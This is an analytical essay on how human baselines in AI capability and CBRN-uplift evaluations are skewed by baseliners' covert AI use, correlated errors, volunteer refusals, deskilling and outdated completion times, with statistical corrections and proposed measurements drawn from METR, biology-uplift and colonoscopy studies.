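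Fixed thresholds have a similar weakness. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) count a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) tasks as material only if the improvement is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the scoring range. If the true improvement were 12% of the range, but a fifth of the controls used AI and improved by the same amount, the measured improvement would be 9.6% and the model's help would not count as material.

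### The best of several attempts

Some evaluators compare a model with the best human attempt because they want to know what a capable person can achieve. If each attempt has a 10% chance of involving secret AI use, the chance that at least one of three attempts does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If people using AI always outperform people working alone, there is also a 27% chance that the best attempt was made with AI.

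The risk of including an AI-assisted attempt rises with the number of attempts. Anthropic's upper threshold on the RNA design exercise is the best score among 57 people. If each had a 2% chance of cheating with AI, there would be a 68% chance of at least one assisted attempt. The risk is lower for any participants who took the test before chatbots existed.

In *AppSci-Bench*, the automated agent beat the average of the two human scores on three of the seven tasks but beat the better score on only one. Using the best score as the baseline therefore matters even when everyone follows the rules. It is also where a single assisted attempt would most damage a supposedly unaided baseline, because the evaluator would keep the assisted score and discard the honest ones.

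### The direction of the error

| Use of the human data | If AI helps people | If AI hinders people |
|---|---|---|
| Average score to beat | The baseline is too high, so the model looks less capable | The baseline is too low, so the model looks more capable |
| Completion time | Tasks look shorter, so the time horizon is too short | Tasks look longer, so the time horizon is too long |
| Control group | The control group does too well, so the model looks less helpful | The control group does too badly, so the model looks more helpful |
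| Best of several attempts | The best score is too high, so the model looks less capable | The best score changes little, because the unaided attempts remain |

When AI improves baseliners' scores, their secret use of it makes a model look less capable or less dangerous than it is. This error favours a developer making an inability argument, even if the developer doesn't know about the cheating. It works against anyone claiming that a model has passed a human baseline, so that claim is stronger if some baseliners cheated.

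AI can also hinder people, mostly when they accept its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answers tend to be wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people without one. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the pattern.

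With these figures, a chatbot that is right on a share *q* of the puzzles changes average accuracy by 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points. This is positive when *q* is above 37.5%, so a chatbot can be wrong more often than right and still raise the average. The break-even point will differ on other tasks, but the calculation suggests that AI help lowers a baseline only where the chatbot usually fails. On those tasks, an inability argument is also most likely to be true, and a cheating baseliner would probably make the evaluator too worried about the model, which is the safer mistake.

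### How much AI helped novices in biology

The most detailed measurements for safety-related tests come from the study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, which Scale AI and SecureBio ran together. Ten people without a science or engineering background, including graduates in English, film and psychology, spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. A separate group of 47 people had a technical background and knew Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without models, usually on a single coding or design task.

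The study's overall figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Adjusted accuracy rose to roughly three and a half times its starting level, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The effect varied widely between tests. Experts without AI had taken some of the same tests.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
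|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment task | 0.167 | 0.778 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – |

The experts beat novices with models on only one test, which covered molecular biology methods and on which the experts averaged 0.325 and the novices 0.253. The novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes, so some of the novices' advantage on other tests may have come from extra time.

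Models alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492, almost twice the novices' average. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models averaged 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this exam published in full online, so leaked answers may explain part of the difference.

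Zhang and colleagues can't rule out secret AI use outside the study's platform, but they consider it unlikely because most participants answering the written questions were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for high scores. If some controls did use AI, the true benefit was larger than the study reports, possibly much larger because the control scores were so low. If AI had produced a tenth of the control answers on the Virology Capabilities Test, the control average without AI would have been about 0.026, not 0.051, and models would have raised scores nearly elevenfold instead of just over fivefold.

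These results suggest a smaller distortion for expert baselines than in the invented example with 0.33 and 0.90. Experts averaged 0.310 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and the models in the study averaged 0.411 alone. If a quarter of the experts had used AI and done as well as those models, the baseline would have risen only to 0.335. But the best model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored 0.61 on this test in November 2026. If a quarter of today's experts cheated and reached that level, the baseline would rise to 0.385, an increase three times as large.

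### Where AI helped little or slowed people down

Participants showed no benefit from AI on Long-Form Virology, the longest task in the study. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the task mostly tested interpretation, and models could help less. A control participant who secretly used a chatbot on this task would have barely changed the result.

In a study at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the subject. They asked 527 people with limited training to write plans for a hypothetical attack, some with a pre-release model and others with only ordinary internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the researchers' definition of material uplift, and the biological plans showed the least effect. Yet graders judged the model's instruction to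 be at expert level or above in 19% to 69% of plans, depending on the subject, so a model can evidently give expert-quality explanations without much improving a beginner's plan.

Their rule was strict, because the model had to help both people who wrote a new plan with it and people who used it to revise an old one. The model may still have helped somewhat in subjects that failed this test. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the extra day of work could account for some of the improvement among those who revised with it. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from summer 2023. It found no significant difference (p = 0.64), but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large one.

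Laboratory trials have had mixed results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. A single control participant who used AI on a phone could have changed that group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so neither figure shows what people could do alone. Active Site's much larger trial found no significant difference between groups in its main outcome.

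Some participants at Los Alamos complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. METR also found in 2025 that experienced programmers worked more slowly on their own projects when they used AI. If 30% of baseliners took 20% longer because of AI, a four-hour task would be recorded as taking 4.2 hours, and models would appear slightly more capable than they are.

Because these results vary so much, an evaluator can't use the effect of AI on one test to correct the baseline for another. The older results may also be a poor guide to what baseliners could do with the models of late 2026.

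### When people and models make the same mistakes

A baseliner who adopts a model's answer also adopts its errors, even if AI leaves the average score unchanged. The evaluator then has fewer independent human judgements than participants. This matters most when human answers serve as the answer key, because a model gets credit for matching them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 online workers who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw a model's suggested labels and others did not. For each excerpt, the researchers kept the labels that at least three of five workers had chosen, then used them to grade the model. The same model scored significantly higher when the workers had seen its suggestions, because their labels had moved towards its own. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more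 confident but were no faster.

Secret AI use therefore makes a model look weaker when the human test-takers do it, but stronger when the people writing the answer key do it. A safety team that used the same contractors for both jobs could make both errors at once. Setting the key by majority vote only partly protects it. If each of five people has a 30% chance of using AI on a given question, at least three will have used it on about 16% of questions, and a mistake they share could win the vote.

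Using a different company's model doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same developer, but also when both were more accurate. A baseliner who secretly consults another company's model may therefore still share many of the tested model's errors, and the overlap may grow as both models improve.

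People filter out some bad answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that participants moved towards a model's wrong guesses less strongly than towards its right ones, but found no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone. Their resistance depends partly on how sure they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time, but only 21% of the time when participants were very confident and knew that the model had been wrong in the previous rounds. An expert working on a familiar subject may resist a chatbot's mistakes, but baseliners are most tempted to ask one when they are unsure, and they rarely get feedback during a test.

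Shared errors also make a baseline less precise than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single source that many people consult privately. If twelve experts work separately but a shared chatbot creates a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of results, their average is only as precise as one from 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 3.75 independent experts. A confidence interval that assumes twelve independent results would be much too narrow.

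### Data that would put limits on the error

An evaluator can rearrange the formula for average scores to estimate what people would have scored without AI:

$$\text{unaided mean} = \frac{\text{observed mean} - p\times\text{assisted mean}}{1-p}$$

This requires an upper limit on *p* and a measured score for people who use AI openly on the same tasks. If a perfect check of twelve people finds no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. With an observed mean of 0.33 and an assisted mean of 0.90, the unaided mean could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.33. A model that scored 0.25 would fall below the recorded baseline, but the evaluator couldn't tell whether it did better or worse than unaided experts. If a check of 60 people found no cheating, the limit on *p* would fall to about 5% and the range would narrow to between 0.30 and 0.33, so the model would score below unaided experts even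 at the bottom of the range.

To measure the assisted mean, the evaluator could pay a few more experts to do the tasks with AI. A cheaper substitute is the score of the best model available when the baseliners worked, but that score is too low if experts improve on the model's answers. The formula also assumes that people who cheat are no different from the rest. If the weakest experts are the most likely to ask a chatbot, they gain more from it than the average expert would, so the true unaided mean could be lower than the formula gives.

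Sometimes the recorded scores alone limit *p*, the share of AI users. Scores can't be negative, so *p* can't exceed the observed mean divided by the assisted mean. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the control group averaged 0.051 on the Virology Capabilities Test and people with models averaged 0.277, so at most 18% of the control answers could have come from people who used AI as effectively as the other group did. This argument works well when the recorded score is low but is almost useless when it is high.

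An evaluator who has no assisted scores can use worst-case trimming, which requires each person's result and not just the average. Suppose ten experts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.37, and the evaluator is confident that no more than two used AI. Removing the two highest scores gives a mean of 0.26, and removing the two lowest gives 0.44. If so, the average of the experts who didn't use AI must lie between these figures, whether AI helped or hindered the others. A model that scores 0.20 is therefore below the unassisted average, but one that scores 0.30 could be above or below it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applied similar bounds to account for participants who didn't hand in all their work, and only one of its two main results held in the worst case.

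In a randomised trial that records who actually used AI, the evaluator can make a simpler correction by dividing the measured gain by the difference in AI use between the groups. In the earlier example, everyone in one group and a fifth of the other used AI, so the 16-point gain becomes 16 / (1 − 0.2), or the true 20 points. The correction assumes that the controls' chatbots were as useful as the model under test and that the record of use is accurate. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* had only participants' own reports of whether they followed instructions, so it used them for description and drew no causal conclusions from them.

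Developers already have much of the data needed for these calculations. McCaslin and colleagues ask them to disclose any evidence that people didn't follow the instructions. If a developer also published the individual scores or times, the number of people it checked, and the AI models available at the time, outsiders could calculate the range and see whether a claim that a model lacks a capability holds at the bottom of that range as well as at the recorded average.

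## How quickly a baseline goes out of date as tools and people change

How fast a baseline goes out of date depends mainly on what AI use it allowed. An AI-assisted baseline from last year can be out of date even if people's own skills haven't changed, because better tools improve their results.

An unaided baseline doesn't depend on the latest model. It goes out of date only if people get better or worse at working alone, different people volunteer, or the rules come to allow more help, as rules permitting web search did when search engines began writing answers. METR ran nearly the same experiment on programmers twice, which provides some evidence of how both aided and unaided baselines age.

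### METR's two developer experiments

For the first experiment, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison. They worked on their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Thomas Kwa of METR recalls in a later note that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster (Kwa, 2026).

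METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten developers returned from the first study and 47 were new. They listed each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, then recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| | First study | Second study, returning developers | Second study, new developers |
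|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

On these figures, AI went from slowing experienced developers down to probably speeding them up, although both of the later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was larger than the second study measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, says that the newer models materially help developers but that the trial method is unreliable.

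### Developers who refused to work without AI

The method had become unreliable because it required people to do half their work without AI. More developers than before declined to take part on those terms, even though METR paid them and let them choose their own tasks. One developer from the first study was torn between helping with the research and using AI.

Of the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them.

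Withholding a small share of tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI cuts the time for the submitted tasks by 4%, as it did for the new recruits, but developers withhold a fifth of their tasks, and AI would halve the time for those. If all the tasks were of similar length, AI would actually cut the total time by 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this pattern in the tasks that developers did submit. The average speedup was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Developers could evidently tell to some extent where AI would help, so the withheld tasks probably included many of those that AI would have sped up most.

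METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have made it easier for developers to refuse. It concluded from its interviews that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and pay a contributing one. It didn't vary the pay at random, so the data can't separate the two. By July, Kwa was writing that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a randomised trial of its effect.

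Refusals like these can distort an unaided baseline. Suppose half of all programmers would take four hours to do a task without AI, and the other half, who are out of practice, would take five. A baseline drawn from both groups would average about 4.5 hours. If the second group stops volunteering, the recorded time falls to four hours, although nobody has become faster. The recorded time could also rise if the best programmers refuse and the evaluator is left with those who need the money.

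### An ageing rate from two studies

METR's two results give a rough idea of how fast an AI-assisted baseline moves. Each is a ratio of the time with AI to the time without it, which was 1.19 in the first study and 0.82 for the returning developers in the second. Dividing one by the other gives:

$$\frac{0.82}{1.19} \approx 0.69$$

Relative to unaided work, then, AI-assisted times fell by about 31% between the studies.

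Chance in the sampling of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole change between the two results. The first confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39 and the second from 0.62 to 1.09, so a constant slowdown of 5% would fit both. But intervals can overlap even when the difference between two results is statistically significant. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the standard calculation on the logarithms puts the ratio of the second result to the first between about 0.50 and 0.95, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change.

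The calculation doesn't cover other explanations for the fall. The figure of 1.19 comes from all 16 original developers, while 0.82 comes from the ten who returned, who may have been the ones AI suited best. The withheld tasks, by contrast, make the fall look too small.

The division also depends on unaided work taking as long in the second study as in the first. If the developers had become 10% slower without AI, because they were out of practice or resented the rule, their AI-assisted times would have fallen by only 24%. A trial comparing the two conditions can't show whether assisted work got faster or unaided work got slower unless people do the same tasks in both years, and these developers were always working on new ones.

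### Faster tools in 2026

METR has since tried a design that avoids the refusals. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, everyone used AI to do the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model extra training) run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which was released about four months later, and each person had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

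This is the most direct measurement so far of an AI-assisted baseline going out of date. Participants did not have to work without AI and could not hold back tasks. But it covers only one task, making a program run faster, which suits AI models particularly well because they can time each attempt and immediately check whether it worked. The result is therefore not enough to assume that people's speed generally rises by a factor of 1.8 every four months.

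Other estimates from 2026 rely on indirect evidence. METR's survey of technical workers also asked about March 2025, as Clawdbytes (2026) reported. The median respondent thought AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable then and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable a year later, which would be a rise of 8% to 54%. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is a recollection, and the developers in METR's first experiment had been wrong even about the direction of AI's effect.

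Kwa used figures from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa used a standard economic formula to allow for this:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here *M* is the factor by which the amount of code increased, *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the factor by which their total output increased. If *β* is one half, an eightfold increase in code means 2.8 times the output. Kwa also gives the increase in code for the two previous quarters, 5.8 times at the start of 2026 and 2.5 times at the end of 2025. By the same formula, these mean 2.4 and 1.6 times the output, so researchers' output would have risen by almost 80% in half a year.

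Lines of code are a doubtful measure. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers may also produce a lot of code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as code for an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. If AI code is wordier by a constant factor, this affects each quarter's estimate but not the change between quarters. Kwa's central estimate for the total effect of coding agents at Anthropic is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

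| Evidence | Time between measurements | Increase in speed or output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's returning developers | Less than a year | 1.45 times |
| Survey answers reported by Clawdbytes | One year | 1.08 to 1.54 times |
| Anthropic's code, by Kwa's formula | Half a year | 1.8 times |
| METR's fixed research task | Two models about four months apart | 1.8 times |

The evidence all points the same way, but the rates differ too much to average. The higher rates come from a leading AI company and from a task that suits AI. Molecular biologists, or programmers who maintain old banking software, may have gained much less from AI.

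### The shelf life of a comparison

Whether any of this matters for a particular baseline depends on how far the model was from it. A simple way to express this is a *shelf life*, the time until the drift in the human results uses up the gap:

$$\text{shelf life} = \frac{\text{margin between model and baseline}}{\text{yearly drift of the baseline}}$$

If a model beats AI-assisted experts by 0.10 on a test, and experts with the latest tools improve by 0.05 a year, they will match the model's score in two years and the comparison will be out of date. Completion times change by percentages, so for them the model's lead and the experts' yearly improvement must both be measured on a log scale.

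Suppose a developer reports that its agent finishes a job in three hours, whereas engineers with AI take four. Suppose also that AI-assisted times fall by 31% a year. This treats the whole change between METR's studies as a year's worth, although they were closer together than that. The shelf life is then:

$$\frac{\ln(4/3)}{\ln(1/0.69)} = \frac{0.288}{0.371} \approx 0.78 \text{ years}$$

After about nine months, engineers with newer tools would be as fast as the agent was in the developer's test, but this estimate is very uncertain. If the engineers' completion times fall by only 5% a year, the bottom of the range from METR's studies, reaching that speed would take more than five and a half years. If their times fall by 50% a year, it would take five months.

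The formula also assumes smooth drift, but people's tools improve in jumps, with each new model. In METR's pilot, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 increased people's speed by much more than a third. A system that took three hours on work that took people with Opus 4.6 four hours would have lost its lead after that one change of model. It therefore makes sense to label an AI-assisted baseline with the model people used as well as the year. Similarly, *TasteVal* assigns its experts the release date of the model that wrote their code.

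A comparison goes out of date only if human performance moves towards the model's score. When a model scores below professionals who use AI, better tools widen the gap, so the claim that it falls short of them remains true. But if people working without AI lose skill, a model that used to score below them can overtake them without improving.

### Whether people lose their unaided skill

The closest evidence on lost skill comes from medicine, where doctors have used AI during colonoscopies for several years. The software analyzes the video from inside the bowel and marks anything that looks like a polyp. Hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds one, so researchers can compare a doctor's unaided work before and after a period of using AI.

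The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The study measured how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during an examination. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found one in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The fall of six percentage points had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

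If AI was the cause, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. The review is cautious about this explanation. Nobody assigned the doctors at random, and a change in season or type of patient could explain some of the difference. After the centres adopted AI, staff may also have sent different patients for examinations without it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

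| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the bottom of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. In the Polish study, the odds after AI were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). A modest loss, with the odds falling by roughly 15% or 20%, fits both studies.

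Another difference is that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI entirely by the last phase and may have recovered their old habits, while the Polish doctors were doing some examinations without AI at centres that were routinely using it. A baseliner who uses a chatbot at work and puts it aside for a five-hour test is more like the Polish doctors.

The effect of AI on people who learn a skill with it from the beginning is less clear. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study had only six doctors, so a difference in talent could easily explain the result. The result also may not apply to chatbots, because detection software shows trainees where to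 look but still leaves them to examine the spot, while a chatbot can write a whole program and leave a student with less to practise.

The Polish percentage can't be applied directly to programmers or biologists, but a similar decline among them could change whether a model appears to outperform experts. If a group of unaided experts averaged 0.33 on a test and later experts did a fifth worse, the later group would average 0.26. A model that scored 0.30 would be below the first group and above the second.

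### Contest results as a record of change

Hacking, programming and data science contests produce new human results every year, which could help show how people's performance changes as they adopt AI. However, it is hard to tell whether a change in scores comes from better entrants or different problems.

Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rates competitors relative to one another. A competitor's rating rises when they do better against the other entrants than expected from the differences in their ratings. If AI made everyone better by the same amount, the ratings would hardly move. Codeforces also tightened its rules on AI use in 2024, so a change in its results since then could reflect how many competitors follow the rules.

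Kaggle, which runs data science contests, scores entries on an absolute measure such as prediction error, but each contest has its own data, so an error of 0.10 on house prices can't be compared with the same error on medical images. An evaluator could ask people to enter an old contest with today's tools and see where they would have finished. But past winners often publish their methods, and the new entrants and their chatbots can look them up.

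Hacking contests have new challenges each year, and organisers may set harder ones if AI makes the old kind too easy. The number of solved challenges could then stay level even if entrants improve a lot. Organisers could fix this by reusing a few secret challenges every year and asking each team which AI tools it used. Even then, the results would cover only people who choose to spend a weekend on a contest, and the mix of those people also changes.

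### Old human times in current use

Evaluators keep using human results long after collecting them, because recruiting new people costs much more than running a new model. METR takes one or two weeks to test a model on its software tasks, which includes making six attempts at each task and checking for cheating. It reuses the existing human completion times.

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it kept 155 of the original 170 and changed the human times for 26 of them. The other 129, more than half of the current 228, still have the human times that METR used for the time horizons it first published in March 2025. People had worked on many of these tasks with the tools and habits of 2024 or earlier. The revision added long tasks, but the number of long tasks that METR had timed with people fell from six to five.

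In October, Fithian (2026) used the same material in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to recalculate the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. He estimated the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for models from the data, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The relation is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

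*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human completion times for new benchmarks whose tasks nobody has timed. It estimates each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures, then converts difficulty to time using tasks with known human times. This saves a lot of money, but the predictions describe people like the ones who supplied the original times. If those people worked without AI in 2024, the prediction for a task written in 2027 is still for someone working without AI in 2024. The method cannot detect whether people have become faster or slower since then.

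Outdated human completion times distort some conclusions more than others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changes the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of the same proportion on every task leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, as does a constant rate of cheating.

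That protection disappears when the times on one scale come from different years. Suppose the best models' horizon rises from one hour to four in 14 months, doubling every seven months. If evaluators timed the short tasks years ago and the long tasks recently, when people working without AI took 1.5 times as long as before, the long tasks would look longer than they should. The horizon would seem to rise to six hours, doubling every 5.4 months. The change in people would have shortened the measured doubling time by nearly a quarter. ErnestScribbler raises a similar worry, which he couldn't test, that METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks.

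Comparisons that depend on where models and people perform equally well can be far more sensitive to the human baseline. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets the figure in its title from such a comparison. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the same measure would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes. The post cites this as a reason to collect better human baselines. The estimated date at which models reach human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

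Psychologists have dealt with ageing baselines for decades. An IQ of 100 is the average score of a sample of people tested at a particular time, and for much of the twentieth century, average scores on the same test rose by about three points a decade in the United States. Someone who scored 100 against norms set 20 years earlier would have scored about 94 against new ones. Publishers therefore test a new sample every decade or two and reset the average to 100. They also give the old and new tests to some of the same people to learn how the two scales relate. METR did the equivalent for its new tasks by testing 14 models on the old and new versions, but it didn't retest the people. AI tools also change how people work much faster than IQ scores rose.

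METR's old human completion times are also becoming less useful. In early 2026, METR described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure. New, longer tasks will need new human times, measured on people who will have spent several years working with AI.

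### Measurements that would settle the rate

The most useful step would be to time people again on tasks that already have human times. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so it could give a sample of them to new contractors with the same qualifications as the old ones and under the same rules. A change in the times would show how far the unaided baseline had moved. METR could also give a second group a fixed older model and a third group the newest one, and repeat the test every year to separate three causes of change. Changes in the unaided group's times would show whether people are losing unaided skill, and changes in the second group's times would show whether they are getting better at using AI. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much the tools have improved.

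A slow drift would be hard to detect. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives a rough idea of how much people's times on one task vary. With that variation and one task per person, a study would need about 80 people in each year for an 80% chance of detecting a 31% fall in times. For the same chance of detecting a 10% rise in unaided times, it would need about 1,200 in each year.

Measuring the same people in both years would require far fewer participants. If people who were fast in the first year were mostly still fast in the second, with a correlation of 0.8 between their log times, about 240 people measured twice would be enough to detect the 10% rise. They would need a different but equally hard task the second time, because otherwise they would remember the answer. Half of them should do the two tasks in the opposite order, in case one is harder.

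Some studies already follow people's ordinary work over long periods. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks the developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI wrote most of their code. *Evolving with AI* (2026) uses monthly logs of what developers typed. The number of characters rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 a month among the others. Such records are easy to collect and reliably dated, but the work itself changes from month to month, and typing more doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. The records would be more informative if the same developers also did a short standard task every few months, with and without AI.

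Evaluators also need to track who refuses to work without AI. For every unaided baseline, they could record how many people they invited, how many declined because of the ban on AI, and how much pay they offered. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly at higher rates. If it randomly offered some developers $50 an hour and others $150, it would learn how many more developers take part at the higher rate, and whether they are faster or slower than those who would have taken part anyway.

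## Which comparison a claim of inability needs

Even an up-to-date baseline from people who followed every rule can be the wrong comparison for a developer's claim. In an invented biology evaluation, a new model scores 0.45. On the same tasks, experts without AI average 0.33, experts with last year's AI average 0.60, and last year's model scores 0.43 on its own.

| The model's 0.45 against | What the developer can conclude | What remains unknown |
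|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI (0.33) | The model does these tasks better than the average expert working alone | Whether the tasks are a fair proxy for the dangerous work |
| Experts with last year's AI (0.60) | The model alone does worse than experts who use AI | How well anyone would do with the new model |
| Last year's model (0.43) | The two models are about equally good when working alone | Whether last year's model was already dangerous |

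A developer could honestly publish any of these conclusions. Only the comparison with unaided experts helps much in judging whether the model lacks a dangerous skill, and it counts against the developer's claim of inability, as did ABC-Bench's finding that every model beat the median biologist. The model's lead over the experts could be due to chance. If the baseline came from twelve experts whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from 0.14 to 0.52. But even a tie with the experts wouldn't show that the model lacks the skill.

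The small gap between the two models may be due to the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later tested both on the harder standard version, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Even a real tie would only show that the new model is no worse than the old one, and if the old one could guide someone through the dangerous work, the new one probably can too.

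### The score at which a model becomes dangerous

An inability argument depends on a number that is missing from the invented evaluation, which is the lowest score that anyone able to do the dangerous work would get. Call it *d*, and write *m* for the model's score and *b* for a human baseline. A model that scores below the baseline is sure to be below the dangerous level only if the baseline itself is no higher than that level:

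$$m < b \quad\text{and}\quad b \le d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m < d$$

If the dangerous level *d* is 0.40, the model in the example scores well below the experts with AI but already above that level. Scoring below the experts' average of 0.60 is therefore reassuring only if the developer can show that even people with that score couldn't do the harm. Such inability is plausible for novices without AI, and perhaps for the cybersecurity apprentices in the example by Goemans and colleagues, but it is hard to believe of experts, whom evaluators usually recruit for their relevant skill.

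Comparisons with unaided experts have the same problem, though less severely because the experts' average is lower. Reed and colleagues call performance below expert level "a natural threshold for 'ruling out' risk". That is reasonable if the worry is that a model could replace an expert. But a developer who wants to rule out that the model could do the dangerous work at all also has to assume that anyone slightly worse than the average expert would fail, and many real experts are slightly worse than average.

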